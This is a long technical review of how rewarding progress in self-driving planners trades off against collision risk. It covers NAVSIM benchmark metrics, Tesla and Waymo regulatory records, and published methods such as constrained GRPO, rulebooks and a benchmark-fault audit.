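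An aggressive retry can succeed by forcing another vehicle off the road. CounterPlay therefore rejects any retry in which another vehicle crashes or leaves the road if that vehicle did not do so in the original version, or did so later. If the best remaining retry also succeeds with new random draws, the policy learns to imitate it while keeping its usual style setting.

After this training, the policy balanced completing tasks and avoiding harm better than the original policy could by driving more aggressively. This suggests that a hesitant planner improves more by learning when to drive aggressively than by doing so everywhere.

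But the experiment does not isolate progress. Wei and colleagues define a style by preferences for safety, comfort, lane position and target speed, and several of these change together. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, which supplies the benchmark and its cautious, normal and aggressive profiles, also defines each style by a list of fixed weights. Changing one weight while holding the others fixed would be easy with the same network. However, the results would still come from a network trained across many styles, which may drive less skilfully at the extremes than a policy trained for a single setting.

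### Why the results differ

Gates limit how much the progress weight can change the risk that a gain in progress offsets. Under PDMS, raising EP from 0.8 to 0.9 offsets a 4.3 per cent risk of failing a gate. Halving the weight on progress lowers this risk to 2.7 per cent, and doubling the weight raises it to 6.3 per cent. It cannot exceed 11.1 per cent, however large the weight becomes. In a summed reward with no gate, doubling the weight doubles the risk that a given gain in progress can offset.

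Varying the progress weight from half to double its usual value therefore changes which plan PDMS scores higher only when the faster plan's added risk is between 2.7 and 6.3 per cent. Many scenes have no such plan. The weight has little effect on an empty road, where driving faster adds almost no risk, or when the faster plan is to pull out directly in front of a lorry, which is almost certain to fail.

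This also helps to explain the ZTRS result. Its EP rose from 63.3 to 83.8 when progress was added to the reward. At EPDMS's weights, a gain of that size would offset about 6.7 per cent of added gate failures, but the four gates together worsened by only about 0.4 points. Most of the extra progress must have come from scenes where the slower planner was cautious for no benefit. A test that removes progress altogether mainly measures this kind of progress, which adds little risk. Raising an already normal weight is more likely to affect scenes where going faster is dangerous.

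The available candidate trajectories also limit how far a planner can respond to a change in the progress weight. ZTRS chooses from trajectories based on human driving, and PerlAD cannot set a target speed above 12 m/s. CLRE penalises driving faster than the original plan to stop its optimiser from gaining progress that way. NAVSIM's cap on EP removes any reward for going beyond the reference distance. A large progress weight could do more harm in a planner without these limits.

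### What a decisive sweep would hold fixed

The evidence firmly supports that rewarding progress makes planners cover more ground. A progress term can also raise collisions in some systems, and CLRE is the clearest case, though its sample is small. None of these studies varies the progress weight alone across several values and reports collisions at each one, so the evidence does not support a general rule that more weight on progress means more collisions, and it cannot be used to estimate how many collisions a given increase would cause.

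A sweep of the progress weight would use the same planner, candidates and scenes throughout and vary only that weight, from zero to perhaps ten times its usual value. The other weights, including any on imitation, would need to keep their ratios to one another. If the planner learns from the reward, each setting would need several training runs to separate the effect of the weight from variation between runs. Each run would also need to be long enough, since Knox and colleagues note that the effect of a collision penalty depends on how well the policy already drives.

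In a test of different progress weights, the other road users should react to the car and follow the same behavioural rules at every weight. In self-play, changing the weight for every driver would change the traffic as well as the planner. Restarting from identical moments with the same random draws, as CounterPlay does, would make the comparison more precise. Counting crashes among other vehicles, as it also does, would include harm that an at-fault rule leaves out.

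The results should report collisions for each dangerous situation the car enters. Collisions per kilometre can fall just because the car drives further on easy roads, and collisions per route can fall just because it never reaches the danger. The results should also give the gaps the car leaves in seconds, since a pass-or-fail check at 0.9 seconds would miss a higher weight cutting the usual gap from three seconds to one.

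A sweep also needs far more driving than the closed-loop tests, which used 10 and 36 routes. If 1 per cent of drives end in a collision at the usual weight, a researcher would need about 7,700 drives at each weight to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 per cent.

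## Assertive driving settings in cars on the road

Tesla and Waymo have both openly made their cars drive more assertively on public roads, where cars cover far more distance than in closed-loop tests of progress weights. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system with a choice of driving styles, and Waymo has changed how its driverless taxis behave in traffic. Neither company publishes the objective its planner maximises, so public records can show which settings a company offered and how its cars behaved, but not whether it raised a progress weight. More assertive driving could also come from a higher target speed, a smaller accepted gap or different training data.

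### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it. In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of early users a version that could roll through some all-way stops, where drivers from every direction must stop before taking turns. Tesla described the feature to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car would roll through only if all seven of these conditions held:

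- The FSD Beta profile settings had the feature switched on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. The filing does not name the profiles that allowed rolling stops, so readers cannot tell from the filing alone how cautious and assertive profiles differed.

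The car rolls through only if every condition is met, but several conditions depend on what it detects. If its cameras miss a cyclist, it can roll through when a full stop might have given it time to notice them. The feature's 5.6 mph speed limit reduces the danger, because a car braking hard from that speed stops in about half a metre. It could still injure someone it failed to see.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. An over-the-air software update disabled the rolling-stop feature. Tesla calls the recall proactive in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, although the decision followed the two meetings.

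Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the feature, but acknowledged that entering an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The lack of known crashes is hard to interpret because the filing does not include the number of rolling stops. Even if the cars had made a million without a crash, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one crash per 330,000 rolling stops.

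Tesla programmed the rolling stop intentionally, as The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* emphasises. It is less clear whether the behaviour behind Tesla's February 2023 recall of 362,758 cars was intentional. Fortune (2023) reported that FSD Beta could behave unsafely around intersections, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane, and did not always follow speed limits. The turn-lane example looks more like a mistake than an assertive choice. No source establishes that a driving-style setting caused these faults.

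### Faster profiles

In October 2025, Tesla added a speed profile called Mad Max. Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile in its release note, which SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* reproduces. For the driver, choosing a profile resembles adjusting the weights of a reward-conditioned policy, but Tesla has not said what the profile changes inside the planner.

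NHTSA asked Tesla for more information after drivers reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The agency also said that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal (2025). The driver is therefore responsible for any speeding, even though Tesla decides how fast each profile drives.

SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports that in July 2026 Tesla removed a setting that let drivers cap how far FSD could exceed the speed limit. The following month, police in Parker stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver blamed FSD. A car at 64 mph needs about twice the braking distance of a car at 45 mph. The police account establishes the car's speed, but it is weaker evidence that FSD set it, and it doesn't connect the speeding to the removal of the cap.

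A road-safety group's test around Brussels provides less anecdotal evidence of speeding. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested. The system also tried to pass cyclists where the law forbids it. A tester would have to drive the same streets under each profile to measure how much the profile contributes to such behaviour.

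On 9 October 2026, NHTSA also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate and has until around 21 January 2027 to do so, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The *ODI Resume* does not connect the alleged speeding to a driving profile.

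### The investigation into traffic violations

NHTSA opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. It had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) breaks down the main allegations by source. Some incidents appear in more than one row.

| Alleged behaviour | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
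|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six red-light crash reports, the car entered the intersection against the light and collided with another vehicle. Four of these crashes injured someone. In at least some incidents, the car had stopped completely before moving off.

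A car might run a red light because its planner puts too much weight on progress or because it misread the signal. The Gigaflow policy runs red lights when its designers lower its sensitivity to them. NHTSA found that several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. This pattern fits a misread signal or a mapping error better than a general willingness to take risks, though it does not rule out such a willingness.

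Mad Max cannot have caused the original 58 incidents, because users began receiving it in mid-October, after NHTSA had opened the investigation. Earlier speed profiles might have contributed, but NHTSA does not mention any in the opening document.

By December, NHTSA had 80 reports and had sent Tesla a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each incident, it asked for the software version, the car's speed when FSD first alerted the driver, and the time between the alert and the violation. It did not ask which speed profile the driver had selected, but it requested vehicle logs, which might record the profile.

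The questions about crashes could reveal more about the planner. NHTSA asked Tesla to report what traffic signal FSD perceived, whether that perception was correct, and what movement FSD planned. If FSD mistook a red light for green, the main fault was in perception, but if it correctly perceived a red light and still planned to go, the planner's decision would need explaining. Even then, the cause might be a bug rather than a deliberate trade-off between progress and safety.

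Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the agency repeatedly extended the deadline for some of them. NHTSA (2026) granted the first extension after Tesla cited the holidays and other work, and Electrek (2026) reported another in February. The latest available filing, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), is dated 20 March and gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its account of the crashes. No available record shows that NHTSA had closed the investigation, upgraded it or obtained a recall by late 2026.

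NHTSA has taken a separate FSD investigation further, upgrading it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, and expanding it to about 3.2 million vehicles (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). That investigation concerns glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility, so the upgrade is not evidence about traffic violations or assertive profiles.

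Outsiders can learn little from the visibility investigation's records. Nearly all of the 55 documents on its public page were either completely blacked out or Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) raised the same problem with federal crash records. A record that a system was engaged does not establish that the system, let alone an assertive setting, caused the crash.

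### Waymo's more assertive taxis

Waymo's cars long had a reputation for being too cautious. EVMagz describes complaints from passengers and other road users that the cars got stuck or hesitated when merging. One regular passenger in San Francisco avoided taking Waymos downtown after her car waited several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture, according to a passage that Human Progress reproduces.

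Waymo has since made its cars what Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, calls "confidently assertive". In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), he said that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic and that cars that are too passive disrupt other road users. This resembles the case against slow driving in CARLA, except that here the delay affects real people.

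electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. It also lists illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and rolling stops among the Journal's examples, and describes Waymo as having confirmed the observations. That goes further than Waymo's own statements. Ludwick would not comment on specific violations, and the Journal's reporter told KRWG (2025) that Waymo denied intentionally making its cars bend the rules. Waymo confirmed that it wanted more assertive driving, not that it had chosen to allow these violations.

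Ludwick acknowledged that the cars make trade-offs and that traffic rules can conflict. For example, a driver should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck may have to do one or the other. A planner that treated the line as a gate would wait, while one that treated it as a weighted term might cross if the opposing lane was clear. The example does not show which approach Waymo uses, or how long its cars would wait before crossing.

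Cars that stop in the wrong place can cause serious disruption. Fortune (2023) included a social media post about six cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, that had blocked a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. Waymo's cars later stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a power outage in the same city. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that these jams show why technical standards should set a minimum requirement for the state a car must reach when it cannot continue normally. Such a requirement would address a different problem from Ludwick's, since a car that is quick to take gaps in ordinary traffic can still have no safe way of handling a blackout.

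NHTSA has also investigated Waymo over cars that allegedly passed stopped school buses. Schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit, and Waymo planned a voluntary software recall. Passing a stopped bus saves time, so an assertive planner could explain the violations, but so could a failure to recognise the bus or its stop sign. No source establishes that Waymo's change in driving style caused them.

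### Crash rates before and after

The companies' crash statistics do not show whether greater assertiveness has made their cars safer or more dangerous. Waymo compares its cars' safety record with that of human drivers, but a car could become riskier than its predecessor and still crash far less often than a person.

Tesla's leaders have cited figures that they say prove FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Researchers told Reuters that Tesla compares FSD crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag with a national rate that includes much milder crashes, as CNA's *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* reports. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks some newer safety features. Both differences make FSD look safer than a like-for-like comparison would.

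Records of traffic fines are no substitute because, as of December 2025, police in California could not ticket a driverless car, according to KRWG, although the state was due to change that law. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, they could only send the company a notice.

A useful comparison would give crashes per kilometre for the same cars on similar roads, before and after the change in style, or under each profile. If the cautious style matches the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, a company would need about 66 million km under each style to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent rise. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 300 km a day would take a little over seven months to cover that distance for one style. Other software updates during that time could also change the crash rate, so randomly assigning cars to the two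 styles over the same months would give a clearer answer.

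## Ways to stop progress from buying risk

Tesla and Waymo keep their planners' objectives private, but researchers have published several objectives designed to limit how much risk a planner accepts for extra progress. Other work corrects the metrics used to evaluate planners. All of these methods still require someone to choose a threshold, a failure rate or a ranking, and they rely on software to detect violations correctly.

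### Paying for progress only on safe plans

One option is to keep the benchmark's score and add a progress bonus that a plan earns only by passing the safety checks. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, trained a planner this way at the Chinese carmaker Chery. A vision-language model proposes a trajectory, one small network corrects its positions, and another corrects its headings. In the last round of reinforcement learning for the positions, the reward is

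PDMS + *λ* × EP × (2 − EP)

with PDMS on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner receives the second part only if the plan passes the collision, drivable-area, time-to-collision and comfort checks. The coefficient *λ* sets the size of the bonus.

The bonus rises quickly at low progress and levels off as EP approaches 1. Raising EP from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.03 to the bonus, while failing a check removes all of it, nearly a full point. With *λ* at 1, the break-even risk of failing a gate for that increase falls from 4.3 to 3.7 per cent. The same increase now offsets a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of failing the time-to-collision check, compared with 10 points under PDMS.

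The bonus discourages small increases in speed that add risk, but it makes risk more attractive when the gain in progress is large. In the left-turn scene, waiting scores 0.583 and earns no bonus because its EP is zero. A clean early turn scores 1 and earns a bonus of 1. The early turn therefore has the higher expected reward at any crash risk below 70.8 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent under PDMS.

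Ma and colleagues tested four values of *λ*, starting each run from the same partly trained planner.

| *λ* | PDMS |
|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified reward) | 88.738 |
| 0.5 | 88.749 |
| 1 | 88.840 |
| 2 | 88.720 |

The best bonus scored only 0.10 points higher than the unmodified reward, and the largest bonus scored slightly lower. Ma and colleagues give no margin of error for this test. In similar comparisons between their trained planners, the margin was about 0.2 points or more, so the differences between the four results may be due to chance. They also report only PDMS for each coefficient, so it is unclear whether the bonus increased progress or how it affected collisions.

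Increasing the penalty for failures did not help either. In two further experiments, the team subtracted up to one extra point for a collision and another for leaving the road, first while training the positions and then while training the headings. Out of 12,146 scenes, the number with a collision penalty went from 204 to 208 in the first experiment and to 201 in the second. The number in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 502 and 522, respectively. These changes are small and don't suggest that the planner became safer. Most of the remaining failures may be mistakes that the planner can't yet avoid, such as misjudging where the road ends, and a higher penalty would do little to prevent them.

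### Ending the drive after a violation

*CaRL* (2025) bases its reward on route completion, much as CARLA's driving score does. In each time step, the car receives

percentage of the route completed in that step × penalty factors − terminal penalty

The penalty factors reduce the credit for progress when the car commits lesser faults. Because they only multiply progress, they don't lower a stationary car's score and can't reduce a moving car's score below it.

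Six events end the drive: hitting anything, leaving the drivable area, running a red light, passing a stop sign without stopping completely, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and staying at or below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. The car then loses any reward it could have earned from the rest of the route. Only collisions and red-light violations also carry a terminal penalty of 1 point.

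This reward gives a car little reason to rush the left turn. The car can wait for well over a minute and still earn full credit for the rest of the route, apart from any discount for delay. But losing future reward is a weak deterrent near the destination, because a car that runs a stop sign in the last few metres has almost none left to lose.

The effect of the collision penalty depends on how many points the planner earns for progress. If a full route earns 100 points, a car with a tenth of the route left gains 10 points by finishing and loses 1 by crashing straight away. Trying to finish then has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever the crash risk is below 91 per cent. If a full route earned 1 point in total, the same penalty would lower that threshold to 9 per cent.

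A reward with gates can also be hard to learn from. A plan that clips the edge of the road scores zero, as does one that drives into a lorry. If every plan the planner samples in a scene fails a gate, they all receive the same score, so the planner can't learn which was closest to acceptable.

### Choosing a failure rate instead of a penalty

Constrained optimisation lets a designer specify how often a planner may fail, and leaves training to find the penalty that achieves it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined this idea with GRPO, the training method that compares each trajectory with others from the same scene. Their method, Constrained GRPO, repeats four steps:

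1. Sample trajectories for a batch of scenes and record which ones fail each safety check.
2. Compare the share of failures on each check with its target.
3. Raise the weight on a check, called its multiplier, if failures exceed the target, and lower it if they are below the target.
4. Update the planner using the new weights.

The weights always add up to 1, so raising one reduces the emphasis on everything else, including progress. Suppose the target for collisions is 1 per cent and the planner crashes in 5 per cent of its plans. The collision weight rises until crashes become rarer. If they fall to 0.5 per cent, the weight drops and progress counts for more again. The designer therefore sets a target crash rate directly, rather than setting a fixed penalty and finding out later what crash rate it produces.

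Girgis and colleagues took a vision-language model that had learned from human driving and trained it further on about 11,000 NAVSIM scenes. They set target failure rates of 1 per cent for collisions, drivable area and driving direction. The main objective was the weighted part of EPDMS, which includes progress, time to collision and comfort. For comparison, they also trained planners on EPDMS itself and on weighted sums of the three checks and the weighted part. One sum gave each of these four terms equal weight. A tuned version gave 80 per cent of the weight to drivable area, where the original planner was weakest.

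The table shows results on NAVSIM's difficult test scenes, all out of 100. The first three measures come from the recorded scenes.

| Training | Collision component | Drivable area | EP | EPDMS, recorded scenes | EPDMS, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| GRPO on EPDMS | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Equal weights, summed first | 89.1 | 62.5 | 96.8 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
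| Tuned weights, normalised first | 93.2 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 62.3 | 38.5 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 95.5 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.6 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 53.6 |

Girgis and colleagues trained six planners without constraints, including three that the table leaves out. On the recorded scenes, all six made more progress than the original planner but scored lower on the collision component. Their EPDMS was also lower in both stages. The better of the two Constrained GRPO versions gained 12.3 points on recorded scenes and 7.2 on synthetic ones, but lost 4 points of EP.

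These results are unusually direct evidence that training on a reward that includes progress can make a planner less safe. EP averaged 96.8 in a version where more than a third of plans left the road, so it can't be zero for every plan that fails a gate. The increases in EP therefore mean that the cars went further. However, the experiment doesn't isolate progress, because the planners also trained on time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. The results also differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that every planner scored higher after training on a score.

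The weights alone don't explain the failures. With equal weights, raising EP from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.008 to the reward, and a collision subtracts at least 0.25. That gain offsets a collision risk of about 3 per cent, close to the figure under EPDMS. Yet the planner left the road twice as often after training with equal weights as after training with EPDMS.

### How normalising can undo a weight

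Part of the explanation may lie in how GRPO normalises rewards, which includes dividing by each group's standard deviation. With several reward terms, a team can add them up and then normalise the total, or normalise each term separately and then add them up. Girgis and colleagues show that if the total comes first, the real influence of a term is

weight × standard deviation of the term / standard deviation of the total

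The standard deviations change from scene to scene, so the influence of each term changes too, even if its weight doesn't.

Lowering the weight on progress may not weaken its effect if training then normalises the total reward. Suppose progress has a weight of 0.02 and staying on the road has a weight of 0.98. If every sampled trajectory in a scene stays on the road, their total rewards differ only by 0.02 times their difference in progress. The standard deviation of the total is also 0.02 times that of progress, so dividing by it to normalise the reward cancels the 0.02. Training then pushes for progress as strongly as if its weight were 1. Normalising progress before multiplying it by 0.02 keeps the push weak.

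Girgis and colleagues saw this pattern in their NAVSIM runs. When they summed before normalising, the weight on drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main objective fell nearly to zero. Even so, EP kept rising for much of training, and the car still left the road too often. When they normalised before summing, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps while EP fell. After about 2,500 steps, collisions had become more common, and the collision weight rose sharply in response.

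The distortion can also make a system too cautious. In a simple test, an agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid in which a fifth of the squares were lava, and its targets allowed a small rate of violations. When the reward terms were summed before normalising, the agent avoided lava almost completely even with small penalty weights, because how often it stepped on lava varied more between attempts than the other parts of the reward. A designer therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether normalising will favour progress or caution.

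Normalising each term separately does not preserve the original objective exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. It also didn't make the fixed-weight versions perform well. With equal weights, normalising first raised EPDMS on recorded scenes from 44.5 to 49.0, still far below the original planner's 65.1.

### What a constraint does not guarantee

A planner can miss a target it was trained to meet, especially in scenes harder than those it trained on. On the recorded test scenes, the better version of Constrained GRPO scored 95.7 on the collision check, 92.8 on drivable area and 98.9 on driving direction, all below the 99 per cent target. On synthetic scenes, it scored 85.3, 83.0 and 89.7.

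PPO-Lagrangian, an older constrained method that uses a critic, had fewer collisions than Constrained GRPO and did better on the synthetic scenes, but it lost much more progress. Most of the safety benefit therefore seems to come from using constraints rather than from the details of Constrained GRPO.

The choice of rate also matters. If 1 per cent of four-second plans fail, that is one failure every 400 seconds of driving. If each plan covers 36 metres, a planner that matched the average American driver's 829,000 km per police-reported crash would crash about once in 23 million plans. Training batches are far too small to tell whether a planner meets that target.

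The target also applies to the average over all scenes. If left turns make up a tenth of the scenes, a planner can crash in 10 per cent of them and still meet a 1 per cent target, provided it never crashes anywhere else. Separate targets for different situations would prevent this, but each situation would need enough examples to measure its crash rate.

A constraint can't control a violation that its detector misses. NAVSIM's at-fault rule doesn't count collisions in which the planner's car is hit from behind, so a planner trained to keep at-fault collisions below 1 per cent could cut in front of other vehicles and be hit from behind any number of times without affecting the collision weight.

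### Ranking safety above progress

If safety ranks strictly above progress, no amount of progress can make up for a safety violation. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking system they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of prioritised rules. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the priorities determine which outcomes are better. Two rules can share a priority, and the designer can leave some pairs unranked.

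Suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, staying in the correct lane second and making progress last. The planner first compares two plans on collisions. If they tie, it compares their lane keeping, and if they tie again, it chooses the one that goes further. There is no break-even risk, because extra progress cannot make up for a higher risk of collision.

This makes the designer's priorities easy to inspect. In Waymo's example of the car stuck behind a delivery truck, the designer would set out in a rulebook which traffic rule comes first. A planner that used a weighted sum might cross the line in one scene and wait in another, depending on how much distance it could gain.

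Deciding when two plans tie is difficult. A learned scorer might give waiting at the left turn a collision risk of 0.0001 per cent and turning after the oncoming car has passed a risk of 0.0002 per cent. Under a strict ranking, the car keeps waiting, and differences this small could keep it there permanently.

Pass-or-fail checks create the opposite problem. Turns that leave very different gaps can score the same on NAVSIM's time-to-collision check. The planner then picks whichever covers more distance, so progress decides the outcome even though it is ranked last.

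A designer can avoid immobilising the car by treating all risks below some tolerance as equal. The planner will then choose the plan that makes the most progress within the tolerance, even if a slightly slower one would be much safer. Like a constraint, the ranking still depends on someone choosing an acceptable level of risk, but the designer can apply that level to every decision instead of to an average.

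### Adding rules and scenes to the metric

Changing the objective won't help if the metric doesn't measure the danger. EPDMS's extra gates and terms cover some of the risks that PDMS misses, so a planner trained on it loses score if it runs a recorded red light to gain progress. But each new rule covers only the behaviour its designers anticipated.

The synthetic scenes in EPDMS's second stage can expose problems without a separate rule for each, because the planner has to recover from a slightly different position or heading. NAVSIM's developers create the camera views with Gaussian splatting, which builds a three-dimensional scene from images. They use images from several drives through the same place.

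In Girgis and colleagues' experiment, the version of Constrained GRPO that summed first scored 9.2 points higher than the original planner on the recorded scenes of the first stage, but 0.8 points lower on the synthetic scenes of the second. Testing on the recorded scenes alone would have missed this weakness. A planner that has learned to drive close to the limits may have little room to recover when it starts from an awkward position, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

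### Scoring the size of the gap

Scoring the safety margin continuously would reward a planner for leaving more room even after it has passed the minimum. Suppose a benchmark replaced NAVSIM's time-to-collision check with a score that rises evenly from 0 at 0.9 seconds to 1 at 3 seconds (the 3-second limit is invented for illustration). Within that range, an increase of 0.1 in EP would offset a drop of only about 0.2 seconds in time-to-collision.

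The change would cut the break-even crash risk of an early left turn with a 1-second gap from 41.7 to 3.3 per cent, because the turn would score only about 0.60 if it succeeded, compared with 0.583 for waiting. With a gap of 3 seconds or more, the turn would still score 1, so the planner would gain little by waiting for a distant car.

In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried using more detailed safety information in training. Their planner generates trajectories to match requested scores, such as full marks for progress and no collisions. They found that requesting high scores produced aggressive plans. The highest-scoring trajectories often lie just inside a pass-or-fail limit, and a network that generates smoothly varying trajectories can easily cross it.

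They replaced the single pass-or-fail labels with labels for each moment of the trajectory, which gave the projected time to collision and whether the car was on the road and on its route. They also added a little random noise to the progress score and to PDMS during training, so that the network wouldn't learn to link an exact score to one particular trajectory.

| Information given to the planner | TTC | EP | PDMS |
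|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS only | 86.9 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| PDMS and its components | 88.8 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| Safety values at each moment as well | 94.9 | 84.0 | 89.4 |

The last change cut failures on the time-to-collision check from 11.2 to 5.1 per cent of plans, while EP fell by only 0.3 points. Much of the risk in the earlier plans therefore added almost no progress. The test still used NAVSIM's pass-or-fail check, so it doesn't show how much room the car left in the plans that passed.

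Better candidates also make a scorer's mistakes less dangerous, because a wrongly approved plan is less likely to cause a crash if few of the candidates would crash. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring plan in each scene averaged 93.6 on the collision component for their planner, compared with 65.0 for iPad. When their planner chose among 60 candidates instead of producing one, EP rose from 84.9 to 90.1 and the collision component from 98.6 to 98.8.

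When a rule is added as a weighted term, higher scores on other terms can outweigh a poor score on it. The same planner had the highest EPDMS in the paper's comparison, 88.9, despite having the lowest reported extended comfort score, 65.2. At EPDMS's weights, losing 20 points on extended comfort lowers the total no more than losing 8 points on EP.

### Training on a different score from the one reported

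A team can fix a loophole in its training reward without waiting for a benchmark to change. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Waymo's Rater Feedback Score. People rate up to three trajectories in each scene, and the score depends on how closely a planner's trajectory matches them. The score has no separate term for distance, so the raters' judgements set the balance between progress and caution.

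The standard score compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan could swerve at 4 seconds without losing points. For training, Lu, Huang and colleagues checked positions at every second from 1 to 5. The standard score also uses whichever rated trajectory gives the planner the best result, which lets a planner specialise in the easiest ones to match. In training, the researchers instead combined the rated trajectories using weights that depend only on the human ratings, so the planner couldn't change the weights by moving closer to one trajectory.

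They then judged each version by the standard score on 100 driving sequences kept out of training. With the unmodified reward, the planner's best score was 7.990. Checking every second gave 7.965, and combining the rated trajectories gave 8.147. The version with both changes reached 8.211 after the team adjusted how strongly the weights favoured the highest-rated trajectory.

The denser checks brought no improvement on their own, but the test was very unlikely to show one because it still left out the positions at 1, 2 and 4 seconds, where the extra checks would have made the most difference. The scores are also the best that each version reached during training, measured on the same 100 sequences, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

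Training a planner on one score and testing it on another can reveal metric exploitation if the two scores have different weaknesses. CARE-Drive's reward and PDMS use the same collision rule and time-to-collision threshold, so a planner that exploits either will score well on both. Zhu and colleagues' playback test was a stronger check because it changed how the simulated car followed the plans.

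### When a planner that ignored traffic beat human drivers

In August 2026, an audit found that a planner could score highly on NAVSIM even if it ignored every other road user. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to a numerical fault and to EPDMS's human-reference filter, which waives any check that the recorded human driver failed in the same scene.

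The fault affects how NAVSIM turns a plan into motion. The software solves a set of equations to estimate the car's speed and steering from the planned positions, and the simulated car then tries to follow the plan. With the software versions in NAVSIM's public instructions, the solver often gave absurd answers on the auditors' computers. In one example, an accurate solution gave a starting speed of about 12.5 m/s, but the default solver gave −491 m/s, or nearly 1,800 km/h in reverse.

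In a set of 32 scenes, the typical plan ended about 20 metres from its start, but the simulated car ended up 5 km away. The software processed the human drivers' trajectories in the same way, so the humans also appeared to leave the road in almost every scene. The filter then removed the planner's penalties for leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and straying from its lane.

Wei, Yu and colleagues tested this with a planner called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and speeds up towards 54 km/h as if the road were empty. The table gives EPDMS on the ordinary test scenes, using only the first stage of the benchmark.

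| Numerical fault | Human filter | Ignore-All | Human drivers | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 79.6 | 74.0 | 67.1 |
| Present | Off | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Removed | On | 13.3 | 88.9 | 86.2 |

The ranking was wrong only when the fault and the filter were combined, and the scores still looked believable. With the filter off, the fault gave nearly every planner a score of zero, which any researcher would notice.

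A second blind planner followed the mapped route but still ignored traffic. It scored 79.2 with the fault and 45.1 without it. Knowing the route therefore added about 32 points in the corrected simulation, a difference that did not show at all in the faulty scores.

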